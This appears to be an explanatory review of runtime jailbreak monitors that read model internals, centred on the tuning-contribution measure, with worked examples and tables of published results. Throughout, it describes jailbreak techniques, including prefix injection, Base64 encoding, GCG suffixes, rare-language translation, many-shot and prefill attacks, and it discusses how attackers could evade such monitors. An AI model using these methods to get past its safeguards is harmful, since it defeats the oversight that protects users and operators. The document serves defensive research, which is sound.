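# Detecting Jailbreaks from Internal Signs of Weakened Safety Training

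## Safety training, jailbreaks and what a runtime monitor decides

A large language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text. Companies that offer these models to the public train them to decline some requests, such as those for help building weapons, but users keep finding inputs, called jailbreaks, that get the help anyway. As a second defence, a runtime monitor checks each exchange as it happens and decides whether to let the answer through. Many monitors judge the text, while some proposed monitors examine the model's internals for signs that its training to refuse is influencing the current response less than usual.

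Developers build a model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) in a large collection of text, much of it from the web. Such a collection can contain up to tens of trillions of tokens (Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques, 2025, *TuCo*). The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may answer or may add more questions like it, because lists of questions are also common on the web.

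Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers first train it on example conversations. They then usually adjust it by reinforcement learning, which makes highly rated responses more likely, or by direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of better and worse responses. Part of this stage trains the model to refuse harmful requests, and much of the rest teaches it to follow instructions and be useful. Some papers call the whole stage "fine-tuning".

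### How a model reads a prompt and writes a response

The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vector through a stack of layers. A layer does not replace the vector. It computes an output and adds that output to what is already there:

final vector = starting vector + output of layer 1 + output of layer 2 + … + output of the last layer

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. For example, with two-number vectors, a starting vector of (1, 0) and layer outputs of (0.2, 0.5) and (−0.1, 1.0) would give a final vector of (1.1, 1.5). The vectors that the model computes for each token at each layer are its activations. Because the total is a sum, researchers can work out how much of it came from a given source, and can copy it at any layer without affecting the calculation.

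Within a layer, a component called attention brings information from earlier tokens, but not later ones, into the vector at each position. A second component then transforms each vector separately. Only the vector at the prompt's last token can therefore include information from the whole prompt, which makes it a natural one to measure.

After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one. This work has two phases, called "prefill" and "decode". During prefill, the model processes the prompt, many tokens in parallel. During decode, it writes the response one token at a time, predicting each token from the prompt and the tokens already written. An early token can therefore determine much of what follows, and several jailbreaks exploit this.

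### Why jailbreaks work

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gave an explanation of jailbreaks that later work still builds on. It defines a jailbreak attack as submitting a modified prompt to get an on-topic answer to a request that developers trained the model to refuse. One of its examples is a mild request: "What tools do I need to cut down a stop sign?"

Their main idea is that training objectives can compete. Training pushes the model to predict text well, follow instructions and stay safe, and these objectives usually agree. A jailbreak is a prompt designed so that a refusal would do poorly on the first two. In "prefix injection", the attacker asks for a response that begins with "Absolutely! Here's". Post-training penalises refusing a harmless instruction about wording, so the model complies. In pre-training text, a refusal would be very unlikely to follow that opening,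 so the model goes on to answer.

Wei and colleagues tested this by pairing attacks with near-copies that lacked the element thought to make them work. GPT-4 gave on-topic answers to 22% of 32 harmful prompts under prefix injection, 6% when the required opening was changed to "Hello!" and 3% with no attack. An attack that banned the usual vocabulary of refusal reached 25%, and inverting its rules reduced that to 0%. The models are old, the prompt set is small, and Claude v1.3 refused every prefix-injection prompt, but the paired design is good evidence that the attacks' specific wording caused the effect, and not just the presence of extra instructions.

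Wei and colleagues traced the conflict to the training objective. They describe the objective for InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, as including a penalty for moving away from the base model's predictions and a reward for continuing to predict pre-training text well. Safety training under such an objective involves a trade-off, and they argued that using a larger model would not remove that trade-off.

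They also proposed a second cause, mismatched generalisation, in which pre-training covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. GPT-4 could read requests in Base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits, and gave on-topic answers to 34% of harmful prompts in that form. The training to refuse may never have covered this kind of input. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand the encoded requests. An attack that combined the encoding with prefix injection, a ban on refusal phrases and further formatting demands got on-topic answers from GPT-4 on 94% of the prompts.

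Both accounts complicate any attempt to measure "the influence of post-training", because instruction following also comes from post-training. A jailbreak that works by giving the model strict instructions uses one product of post-training against another, so the influence of safety training can drop without an equal drop in the influence of post-training as a whole.

The explanation remains a hypothesis. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls it a prominent one, but describes the reasons safeguards fail as still not well enough understood. Studies of model internals have since given it some support. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that, in two small open models, some attention components push towards continuing the text, others support refusal, and the two groups compete.

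Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines a jailbreak of Claude 3.5 Haiku in which the prompt hid the word "bomb" in the initials of other words. The model began to give instructions. Internal features that favour grammar and consistency kept the sentence going even after the model had internally registered a dangerous request, and it refused only once the sentence was complete. The internal sign of danger therefore came before the refusal, which is the order a monitor of internals needs. However, this is one case, and the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation.

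*Jailbreak Context Lingers* (2026) reviews two other findings from earlier research that are relevant to where a monitor should look. Recognising harm and producing a refusal correspond to separable directions in a model's activations, so a model can recognise that a request is harmful and still answer it. The effect of safety training can also be concentrated in the first tokens of a response and weaken later.

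### When a monitor can act

A monitor can intervene after the model has read the prompt but before it generates the first token, during generation, or after the response is complete.

Stopping before the first token is the cleanest option, since the user sees nothing harmful and the operator does not pay to generate the response. *PGuard* (2026) describes a monitor from Alibaba that reads the activations of the model it protects and can give a verdict at this point. A text classifier can act slightly earlier, before the model runs, but a monitor of internals has to wait until there are activations to read. It also needs access to the model's internal state. *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak defences by Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), points out that this requirement rules out models that outsiders can reach only through a remote interface.

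At this stage the model has not yet responded, so the monitor has to predict whether the attack will work, and many attacks fail. In *SoK*, a separate survey with its own experiments, Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that rewriting a harmful request sometimes stops a model from giving the harmful answer it gave to the plain request. This happened in 20.3% of cases among models the team ran locally and 4.2% among commercial models behind an interface. In some of these cases the model could not make sense of the new wording. Flagging every attempted jailbreak is therefore a different task from flagging only successful ones, and a score on one task is weak evidence of performance on the other.

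A monitor has better evidence with each token the model generates. *PGuard* judges the text so far using activations from the same computation that predicts the next token. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic design that assesses the prompt and then evaluates the response in batches of tokens as the model produces them. But such a monitor judges unfinished text. *FreoStream* (2026) attributes both the blocking of sensitive but harmless passages and some missed jailbreaks to this lack of future context.

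Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, tested how two existing classifiers built for complete responses, Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen and WildGuard-7B, perform on unfinished ones. On complete responses from the team's own test set, both scored above 95% on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. When they checked the same kind of text sentence by sentence, each flagged about 45% of the safe responses at some point. One wrong verdict anywhere in a response counts as a false alarm, so frequent checks give a monitor more chances to be wrong. The team's own classifier, SentGuard, was trained on partial responses. Averaged over five test sets, it caught 90.5% of unsafe responses within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.41% of safe ones. It also holds each sentence back until it has passed the check.

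A check on the complete response can use the most context, but for many products it comes too late. Chat services usually stream text as the model writes it, and a check at the end cannot withdraw what the user has already read. A service can withhold the answer until the check is done, but this makes the user wait. Hong and colleagues note that when the model operates tools, such as sending an email or running code, a check on the output cannot undo actions already taken.

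### Thresholds and errors

Whatever it reads, a monitor usually ends with a score, and someone has to choose the threshold at which the score triggers action. The action may be a report, an interruption or an attempt to steer the response elsewhere. Take nine invented exchanges, four of them successful jailbreaks, with a score on which higher means more suspicious:

| Exchange | What it was | Score | Threshold 0.75 | Threshold 0.50 |
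|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Jailbreak | 0.95 | Caught | Caught |
| B | Jailbreak | 0.80 | Caught | Caught |
| C | Harmless | 0.70 | Passed | False positive |
| D | Jailbreak | 0.60 | False negative | Caught |
| E | Harmless | 0.40 | Passed | Passed |
| F | Jailbreak | 0.35 | False negative | False negative |
| G | Harmless | 0.30 | Passed | Passed |
| H | Harmless | 0.20 | Passed | Passed |
| I | Harmless | 0.10 | Passed | Passed |

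A false positive is a harmless exchange that the monitor flags, and a false negative is a jailbreak that it lets through. The false positive rate is the share of harmless exchanges flagged, and recall is the share of jailbreaks caught. At a threshold of 0.50, the monitor flags one in five harmless exchanges, a false positive rate of 20%, and catches three in four jailbreaks, a recall of 75%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 lowers the false positive rate to 0% and recall to 50%.

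Researchers often summarise performance across all thresholds with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen jailbreak scores above a randomly chosen harmless exchange. The table has 4 × 5 = 20 such pairs, and the jailbreak scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUC is 0.85, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

AUC is useful for comparing signals but is a poor guide to deployment. If exchange C had scored 0.99 instead of 0.70, the AUC would fall only to 0.75, but a monitor that had to avoid all false alarms would catch none of the jailbreaks instead of half. Operators need to know recall at a fixed, low false positive rate. At a million harmless exchanges a day, a 1% false positive rate means 10,000 are wrongly flagged. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds in their first experiments so that the system would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. This refusal rate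 counts every blocked exchange, including those rightly blocked, so an operator can measure it without labelling each conversation.

### The argument in five premises

The case for monitoring a model through signs of weakened post-training depends on five premises:

1. The influence of post-training on one particular response can be measured. The most direct candidate is tuning contribution, a number from 0 to 1 that Nuti and colleagues defined for the share of a model's computation due to fine-tuning.
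2. Successful jailbreaks lower that influence.
3. Harmless use seldom lowers it.
4. An attacker cannot easily obtain a harmful answer while the reading stays normal.
5. The measurement costs less than having a separate model read the text, for similar protection.

Premises 1 and 2 together establish that a signal exists. If premise 3 fails, operators cannot act on that signal without blocking ordinary users. If premise 4 fails, the monitor works against known attacks only until someone designs a new one to evade it. Premise 5 concerns the alternatives, which include text classifiers and probes, small classifiers that developers train on a model's activations to recognise harmful exchanges directly. A monitor that satisfied the other four premises but cost more than these alternatives could still be worth adding to them, but only if it caught jailbreaks that they miss.

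## Tuning contribution: the share of a response due to fine-tuning

Nuti and colleagues compute tuning contribution (TuCo), the candidate measure for premise 1, using both the fine-tuned model that users talk to and the base model it came from. Companies that train their own models have both, and outsiders can download both for open models such as Llama 3. The method needs no examples of jailbreaks because it doesn't involve training a classifier.

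TuCo compares the two models layer by layer within a single run of the fine-tuned model, rather than giving both the same prompt and comparing their outputs.

### Splitting each layer in two

The fine-tuned model processes the prompt as usual. At each layer, the software also feeds the incoming vectors to the same layer of the base model. The base layer's output is the pre-training component. The fine-tuned layer's output minus the pre-training component is the fine-tuning component. Adding the two back together gives the fine-tuned layer's own output, so the run continues exactly as it would have without the measurement:

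next vector = current vector + pre-training component + fine-tuning component

The comparison is between what a base layer and the corresponding fine-tuned layer do with identical input, which comes from the earlier fine-tuned layers. For example, the base model's twentieth layer works on vectors produced by the first nineteen fine-tuned layers, not by the base model's own.

After the last layer, the software adds up the pre-training components from all layers and, separately, the fine-tuning components, using only the vectors at the prompt's last token. Then:

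TuCo = size of fine-tuning sum ÷ (size of pre-training sum + size of fine-tuning sum)

The size of a vector here is the sum of its entries with any minus signs dropped (the L1 norm), so (3, −1) has a size of 4. Using only the last token of the prompt keeps the other tokens from diluting the measurement and allows it to be computed before the model writes anything. This takes roughly one extra pass over the prompt.

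Take an invented model with two layers and two-number vectors:

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Sum | Size of sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training component | (3, 1) | (2, 2) | (5, 3) | 8 |
| Fine-tuning component | (1, 0) | (0, −1) | (1, −1) | 2 |

TuCo is 2 ÷ (8 + 2) = 0.2. In their plain-language summary, Nuti and colleagues present such a result as a percentage, as in "30% tuning contribution". The percentage is only an approximate share, because the second entries of the two sums in the table partly cancel. Together the sums make (6, 2), which has a size of 8, not 10. The ratio also ignores direction, so a fine-tuning sum of (−1, 1) would give 0.2 as well, although it pushes the model the opposite way.

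The problem is bigger if the fine-tuning components are (4, 0) in the first layer and (−4, 0) in the second. Their sum is (0, 0), so TuCo is 0, even though fine-tuning changed both layers by more than before. The first change was still in the vector passed to the second layer, and may have altered that layer's output. Adding up the sizes layer by layer, instead of taking the size of the sum, would give 8 ÷ (8 + 8) = 0.5. But this would also count a lot of activity that has no net effect, so it is not clearly better.

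### The reasoning behind the ratio

The motivation for TuCo is an idealised picture of fine-tuning, in which a base model consists of circuits, parts of the network that each carry out some task, and fine-tuning adds new circuits without changing the old ones. In this picture, the fine-tuning component at each layer is exactly what the new circuits output. Nuti and colleagues prove that their split exists for any fine-tuned model, whether or not anyone can identify its circuits. This is close to automatic, since the fine-tuning component is defined as what the subtraction leaves over. They also prove that if someone identified a set of added circuits, the circuits' outputs would sum to the same fine-tuning component.

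The fine-tuning component that TuCo measures is not a separate safety module, because post-training changes weights throughout a model and strengthens mechanisms that are already there. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) compared the weights of base models with those of their post-trained versions. Post-training had changed all 291 weight arrays in Llama-3.1-8B and 337 of 339 in Qwen2.5-7B. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examined how models come to agree with a wrong answer stated in the prompt, and found the mechanism already present in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. The ten early-layer attention components that contributed most to it in the post-trained model had an average effect of 0.116 in that model, compared with 0.051 in the base model. TuCo would count the increase as fine-tuning and the original strength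 as pre-training, which is a reasonable way to divide the effect.

The ratio itself comes from a mathematical bound. Let β be the highest value that the ratio reaches at any layer, using the sums so far and all the prompt's tokens. Let L be the number of layers, M the largest size that a base layer's output can have, and B a limit on how much that output can change for a given change in its input. Then:

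difference between the two models' final states ≤ L × M × (1 + B)^L × β ÷ (1 − β)

The proof treats the fine-tuned model as the base model with a term added at every layer. These terms create a gap between the two models' states, and each later layer can widen it by a factor of at most 1 + B. The final gap therefore cannot exceed the largest accumulated sum of the added terms, multiplied by 1 + B once per layer. If β is 0, nothing is added and the two models finish in the same state.

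This gives some reason to look at a ratio of this kind, but it proves little about TuCo. A small β keeps the final states close, but they can also be close when β is large. The multiplier (1 + B)^L can also be enormous. With B = 1 and 32 layers, it is about 4.3 billion, so the bound would constrain the final states only at tiny values of β. TuCo also differs from β because it uses only the ratio at the last layer and the last token. In the cancelling example above, TuCo is 0 but β is 0.5, so the bound allows the two models to end up far apart.

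TuCo replaces β because β depends on the order in which fine-tuning and pre-training make their contributions. Suppose fine-tuning writes a vector into an empty residual stream and removes half of it, and pre-training then does the same. β is 1 even though each has contributed equally, while TuCo is 0.5. Because TuCo uses only the last layer, the contributions of fine-tuning and pre-training also always add up to 1.

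### Comparing only the final states

The simpler alternative, which lets each model run on its own and compares where they finish, is called OutputCo:

OutputCo = size of (fine-tuned final state − base final state) ÷ (size of base final state + size of that difference)

Nuti and colleagues constructed a case in which OutputCo is 0 and TuCo is not. (The printed formulas contain a slip, but the accompanying values work.) The vectors in this case are single numbers. The base model starts at 0, its first layer adds 1, and its second layer adds a copy of its input, so it ends at 2. In the fine-tuned model, the first layer adds 2 and the second adds nothing, so it also ends at 2. The pre-training components are 1 and 2, because the base model's second layer would have added 2 when given an input of 2. The fine-tuning components are 1 and −2. The two sets of components sum to 3 and −1, so TuCo is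 1 ÷ (3 + 1) = 0.25, while OutputCo is 0 because both models end at the same value.

They also compared the two measures on Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta. Each prompt listed harmless questions beginning "Could you tell me", all answered "No", and ended with a question about whether it would rain. As the list grew, OutputCo at first fell and TuCo rose. They suggest that repeated refusals activate what fine-tuning taught the model, even after its output has stopped changing. That may be right, but a base model would probably also continue a list of "No" answers, which would bring the two final states together without any change in safety behaviour. They show that the measures differ, but report no comparison of how well each predicts jailbreaks.

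### Turning the fine-tuning component up and down

If the fine-tuning component matters, changing its size should change the model's behavior. Nuti and colleagues tested this on nine open models by multiplying the component at every layer by a factor α, using seven values from 0.75 to 1.25. Setting α = 1 leaves the fine-tuned model unchanged.

The tests covered 23 behaviours, including political views, religious beliefs and personality traits, with 1,000 yes-or-no questions for each. Each test used four-fifths of the questions to choose α and the remaining fifth to measure its effect, rotating through all five parts, so that α was not fitted to the questions used for scoring. Averaged over the behaviours, choosing α to raise agreement increased it by 1.55 to 5.18 percentage points, depending on the model. Choosing α to lower agreement also worked for all nine models. One of the larger individual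 effects was in Llama 2 13B, where increasing the fine-tuning component by 25% increased agreement with Christian beliefs by 24%. Tuning α also produced statistically significant gains on 71% of the tasks in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

This is the only one of their experiments that intervenes in the model, so it is the best evidence that the component's size has some causal importance. However, it does not test harmful requests. None of the 23 behaviours is refusing to help with a crime, for example. The sample responses from Llama 2 7B even suggest that trained caution can persist after a moderate reduction in α. When asked whether it would endorse strict immigration policies, the model declined to take a side at both α = 1 and α = 0.75. These are only a few samples, and the obvious way to test this would be to lower α on plain harmful requests and count how many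 the model then answers.

### Web text, chat and attacks

As a first check on TuCo itself, Nuti and colleagues compared its values on chat conversations from a fine-tuning dataset and on 97-token extracts from web pages. As expected, TuCo was higher for chat. The AUC was 1.0 for both Llama 2 models and Llama 3 8B, and at least 0.89 for every other model except Zephyr Gemma 7B, where it was 0.63.

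Formatting may account for part of this. Chat models receive prompts with markers that show whose turn it is, and a base model may never have learned to use them. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that the base version of Qwen3-1.7B produced gibberish when given chat-formatted prompts. TuCo is measured at the last token, which in these prompts is often part of the formatting, so some of the fine-tuning component could reflect the ability to read the format. Comparing prompts in the same format should remove most of that effect, which makes the jailbreak experiments more informative than this one.

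They then tried three families of attack, taking the harmful requests for the first two from a standard set called AdvBench:

- Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) attacks add a string of tokens that often looks like nonsense. The attacker finds it by repeatedly calculating which substitutions would make the model more likely to comply, which requires access to the model's weights.
- Conjugate prompting translates the request into a language that is rare in the training data. They used Swahili and Malayalam, with English, Japanese and Hungarian for comparison.
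- Many-shot jailbreaking fills the prompt with examples of harmful behaviour before making the request.

The table gives AUCs for the first two. The GCG column compares harmful requests with and without the attack string. Each language column gives the chance that a request in that language has a higher TuCo than one in Swahili or Malayalam, so a value below 0.5 means the expected order is reversed.

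| Model | GCG | English | Japanese | Hungarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | not given | 0.98 | 0.12 | 0.77 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.80 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3 8B | not given | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.96 | 1.0 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.78 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.94 |
| Zephyr Gemma 7B | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.23 | 0.19 |

The GCG separation is good in four of the five models with a figure. (The published labels for that column, read literally, put the attacked requests higher, but the text reports that they are lower, so the labels are probably a slip.)

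In Llama 2 13B, TuCo clearly follows each language's share of the web. It is highest for English (50.5% of the web), followed by Japanese, Hungarian, and finally Swahili and Malayalam (under 0.1% each). The pattern is weaker in other models. In Gemma 7B, a Japanese request has a higher TuCo than a Swahili or Malayalam one in only 12% of pairs. The order also reverses for Hungarian in Llama 3 8B, and for both Japanese and Hungarian in Zephyr Gemma 7B. Zephyr's result could be discounted because its developers trained it more for helpfulness than for safety, but Gemma and Llama 3 did receive safety training. A monitor with a single threshold for all languages would be unreliable on these models. The experiment also used only harmful requests, so it doesn't show whether harmless Swahili requests would score just as low, which would affect the rate of false positives.

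For many-shot jailbreaking, TuCo fell as the number of examples rose in Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Gemma 7B. In Llama 3 8B it fell only up to 13 examples, by which point a high percentage of the model's responses were already harmful. More examples make this attack stronger, so TuCo varied with the attack's strength and not just its presence. But more examples also make the prompt longer, and length by itself might lower TuCo. In the experiment with repeated "No" answers, TuCo initially rose on Llama 2 7B as the prompts grew, which suggests that the content of the examples also matters.

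### Successful and unsuccessful attacks

A monitor based on TuCo would be more useful if it could distinguish successful attacks from failed ones. To test this, Nuti and colleagues mixed benign prompts, plain harmful requests, and harmful requests with GCG strings they had optimised against Llama 2 7B. They generated eight responses of at most 30 tokens to each prompt and searched them for phrases typical of a refusal. A harmful prompt counted as a successful jailbreak if at least two responses contained none of these phrases. The AUC is the chance that a successful jailbreak has a lower TuCo than a prompt from the rest of the mixture.

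| Model | AUC | Success with attack | Success without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 0.94 | 7.42% | 6.92% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.87 | 1.1% | 0.19% |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.87 | 85.13% | 29.23% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.83 | 16.36% | 0.19% |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.66 | 76.01% | 33.08% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.51 | 0.24% | 0.96% |

Four of the six models have an AUC above 0.8. The AUC of 0.51 for Llama 3 8B is equivalent to guessing, but it is not much evidence against TuCo because almost no attacks on that model succeeded, which left hardly anything to detect. The 0.66 for Vicuna 13B is stronger evidence against TuCo, since three-quarters of the attacks on that model succeeded and TuCo still separated them poorly from the rest.

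Even the good figures may not show that TuCo can tell successful attacks from failed ones, because the comparison group mixed failed attacks with benign prompts and plain harmful requests that the model refused. A score that only responded to the attack string could do well on this mixture. Suppose every successful prompt contained a string, and so did a third of the comparison group. A string detector would rank the successes above the two-thirds without a string and tie them with the third that had one, for an AUC of 2/3 + 1/6 = 0.83, without distinguishing successful attacks from failed ones. If failed attacks made up nine-tenths of the comparison group, the same detector would reach only 0.55, and an AUC of 0.83 would be impressive. The published figures do not separate the groups. TuCo may well reflect success and not just superficial features of the prompt, but establishing this would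 require a comparison restricted to attacked prompts.

The labels have weaknesses too. The list of refusal phrases includes "However,", "Please note that", "illegal" and even "Hello!", so a harmful answer that opens with a legal warning would count as a refusal. Nonsense would count as a jailbreak, whereas Wei and colleagues required an on-topic answer. The labels could also make TuCo look better than it is, because phrases such as "As an AI language model" are products of fine-tuning. A score for the influence of fine-tuning may partly be predicting whether the response will open with stock wording. The benign prompts are some protection against this, because they count as non-jailbreaks even when the model answers them without refusing, but again the AUC does not show how they scored.

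The appendix names a second measure, recall at a false positive rate of 5%, which an operator would need, but the paper gives no results for it.

None of this contradicts what TuCo's inventors, Nuti and colleagues, claim for it. They state more than once that it is an analysis technique and "not intended as an adversarial attack detection method". They suggest that developers could use it to find the kinds of prompt on which fine-tuning has little effect and add such prompts to the training data. They leave its use in defences against attacks to future work.

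### Size and influence

Premise 1 is about how much fine-tuning influences a response, but TuCo measures the size of fine-tuning's contribution, which can be small even when its influence is large. Suppose fine-tuning makes a small change in an early layer that marks a request as harmful, and layers inherited from the base model turn this mark into a strong push towards refusal. TuCo attributes the small change to fine-tuning and the strong push to pre-training, so the reading could be low even though the model would not have refused without fine-tuning. This is plausible because post-training often strengthens existing mechanisms, as in the work on agreement with wrong answers.

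*Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) uses separate methods to measure how far fine-tuning changes a model's internal representations and to find which components cause its outputs. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) swaps whole groups of layers between base and fine-tuned models. In OpenMath2, a model fine-tuned on mathematics, the late layers shifted the scores towards the mathematical target by more than three logits even when they received their input from the base model's early layers. (Logits are the raw scores from which a model computes probabilities, and a three-logit shift between two tokens multiplies the odds by about 20.) A large effect of fine-tuning can therefore depend very little on how fine-tuning changed the earlier layers. TuCo cannot show this, because it runs base layers on the fine-tuned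 model's states but never runs fine-tuned layers on the base model's states.

TuCo also combines the effects of everything the model learned in post-training, so it isn't specific to safety training. In a jailbreak such as prefix injection, which uses the model's instruction following to override refusal, the fine-tuning sum may change direction but not size, leaving TuCo unchanged. The Vicuna results also suggest this lack of specificity. Nuti and colleagues include Vicuna among the models with safety-specific training, but their appendix describes it as fine-tuned only to follow instructions. If the appendix is right, TuCo separated attacked from plain requests in a model with little safety training to weaken, and it would have detected a drop in the influence of instruction training in general.

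So premise 1 holds in a weak form. TuCo is well defined for a single input, and scaling the component it measures changes behaviour, but it does not yet measure how much safety training influenced a response.

### Whether jailbreaks work by lowering it

The evidence for premise 2 is a fairly consistent correlation across three quite different attacks, with the exceptions already noted. Nuti and colleagues conclude in the abstract that weakening the effect of fine-tuning "plays a role" in the attacks' success. Elsewhere they use stronger wording, describing the attacks as implicitly turning down α.

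But a jailbreak changes the prompt, which can change many things at once. A Swahili request, a string of nonsense and a very long list of examples all differ from typical fine-tuning conversations. The unfamiliar input might both lower TuCo and make the model comply, without the drop in TuCo itself causing the compliance. Nuti and colleagues take their results as support for the idea that training objectives compete. The results fit mismatched generalisation about as well, since safety training that never covered Swahili would also contribute little to a response in Swahili.

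Two experiments would help separate cause from correlation. In the first, researchers would raise α on successful jailbreaks until TuCo returned to its usual level, then check whether the model began to refuse. In the second, they would lower α on plain harmful requests that the model refuses until TuCo matched that of a jailbreak, then check whether the model complied. Both experiments would use the method already applied to political and religious questions. Measuring TuCo on jailbreaks written in ordinary English, such as role-play or prefix injection, would also be useful. These look much more like normal chat, so they would be a harder test.

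All of the tested models date from 2023 and 2024 and have at most 13 billion parameters. No replication of the jailbreak results on newer or larger models appears to have been published as of December 2026. *Cross-Prompt Inference Mitigates Rare-Class Suppression in Imbalanced VLM Finetuning* (2026) applies TuCo to a model that handles both images and text, to investigate why fine-tuning on unbalanced data makes it overlook rare categories. It also rescales the fine-tuning component by factors as low as 0, which removes the component from every layer. This suggests that the technique can extend to other kinds of model, but it has no bearing on jailbreaks.

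The old results may not carry over to newer models. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* found that the size of the change to the weights, relative to the weights, averaged 0.006 in Mistral v0.3, 0.045 in Llama-3.1-8B and between 0.110 and 0.156 in the Llama 3.2 models. With differences this large, a TuCo of 0.2 could be low for one model and high for another, and an operator would have to set a new threshold for each version. Many recent models also write out long reasoning before they answer. A measurement at the last token of the prompt comes well before these models settle on a response, so it may predict the outcome less well than it did for models that began answering immediately.

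## Other ways to compare a model with its base version

TuCo compares the fine-tuned and base models layer by layer. Researchers have also compared the probabilities that two models give to the same text, and used the difference between two models' weights to decide which activations to watch. Comparing probabilities avoids one weakness of TuCo, because it measures how training changed the model's predictions rather than the size of an internal vector. However, the results depend heavily on which second model researchers choose.

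### The likelihood ratio

A language model gives a probability to any text: the probabilities of its tokens, each predicted from the ones before, multiplied together. The likelihood ratio compares this figure for a model with safety training ("aligned") and one without ("unaligned"):

score = log p(text, unaligned model) − log p(text, aligned model)

A positive score means the text is more probable under the unaligned model. Suppose a response has three tokens. The unaligned model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, and the aligned model gives them 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, so the models differ only on the first token. The products are 0.1 and 0.02, so the text is five times as probable under the unaligned model, and the score is log 5, or about 1.6.

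Li, Karan and Chen (2025) tested this score as a jailbreak detector in *Blink of an eye*, which is mainly a theory of why a model's output can change character within a few tokens. The theory treats a model as a mixture of components, such as a safe one and an unsafe one, with each new token narrowing down which component the text belongs to. If the unsafe component gives the text a high probability compared with the whole model, a jailbreak has probably worked.

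Nobody can extract the unsafe component of a model, so the team substituted a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fine-tuned to stop refusing. The harmless prompts came from a large collection of dialogues and a set of innocent questions that models often refuse by mistake. The team kept only those that Llama answered. The table gives recall at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Attack | Ratio on prompt | Ratio on response | Aligned model only, prompt | Aligned model only, response | Network trained on activations |
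|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN (automated search for fluent attack text) | 0% | 8.2% | 0% | 20.5% | 100% |
| GCG | 0% | 3.0% | 57.6% | 15.0% | 95.6% |
| Multi-turn | 2.8% | 0% | 5.6% | 57.0% | 87.3% |
| Many-shot | 6.3% | 0% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 100% |
| PAIR (a second model rewrites the request) | 0% | 6.1% | 0% | 1.5% | 83.3% |
| Prefill (the attacker writes the response's first words) | 7.7% | 5.1% | 7.7% | 41.6% | 100% |
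| Miscellaneous | 0% | 10.0% | 6.3% | 20.0% | 66.3% |

A score with no information would catch about 1% of attacks at this threshold. The ratio on the response catches more than that for five of the seven groups, but never more than 10%. The two "aligned model only" columns use that model's log-probability without comparing it to the base model's. On responses, this did better than the ratio for six of the seven groups, so adding the base model mostly made detection worse. The last column shows results for a small network trained on examples of jailbreaks, which catches far more attacks than the other methods in every group.

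Li and colleagues suggest that the stand-in could explain the poor results. It may well have contributed, but a better stand-in might not fix another problem. When the aligned model writes a response by sampling from its own probabilities, the score cannot be above zero on average, and it is zero only if the two models make identical predictions. A refusal therefore scores well below zero, while an answer that both models would give scores close to zero. Successful jailbreaks and harmless questions both produce answers of the second kind, because the stand-in differs from the aligned model mainly in not refusing. The test used the score to separate two groups that should have had similar scores. The score might be much better at telling refusals from answers, but an operator can see a refusal without it.

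This argument does not cover the ratio on the prompt, which neither model wrote, but that version did no better.

### Divergence along the response

A likelihood ratio gives one number for a whole text. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence can show where in the text two models differ, because it compares their predictions for every possible next token:

divergence at one position = sum over all tokens of p(aligned) × log [p(aligned) ÷ p(base)]

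Both models receive the same prompt and partial response. The divergence is zero if their predictions are identical and grows as the predictions differ more. Suppose there are only two possible first tokens, "I" (for "I cannot") and "Sure". If the aligned model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the base model gives them 0.3 and 0.7, the divergence is 0.9 × log 3 + 0.1 × log (1/7), or about 0.79. If the aligned model later gives two tokens 0.6 and 0.4 and the base model gives each 0.5, the divergence is only 0.02.

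Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, paired each of 330 harmful instructions with a harmful answer from a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo. They fed the pairs to the chat and base versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B and compared the two versions' predictions token by token. In both families, the predictions diverged much more over the first few tokens than later. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, found a similar pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, with a divergence of about 1.8 at the start and about 0.5 further on.

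Experiments with forced openings support the idea that safety training mostly changes how a response begins. Qi and colleagues got harmful responses from the Llama base model on 68.6% of the instructions. When they made it begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. For Gemma it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. The base models could already continue a refusal, so post-training only had to teach them to start one. In the aligned models, the rate of harmful output rose from near zero to over 50% as the team forced more of the opening tokens of a harmful answer.

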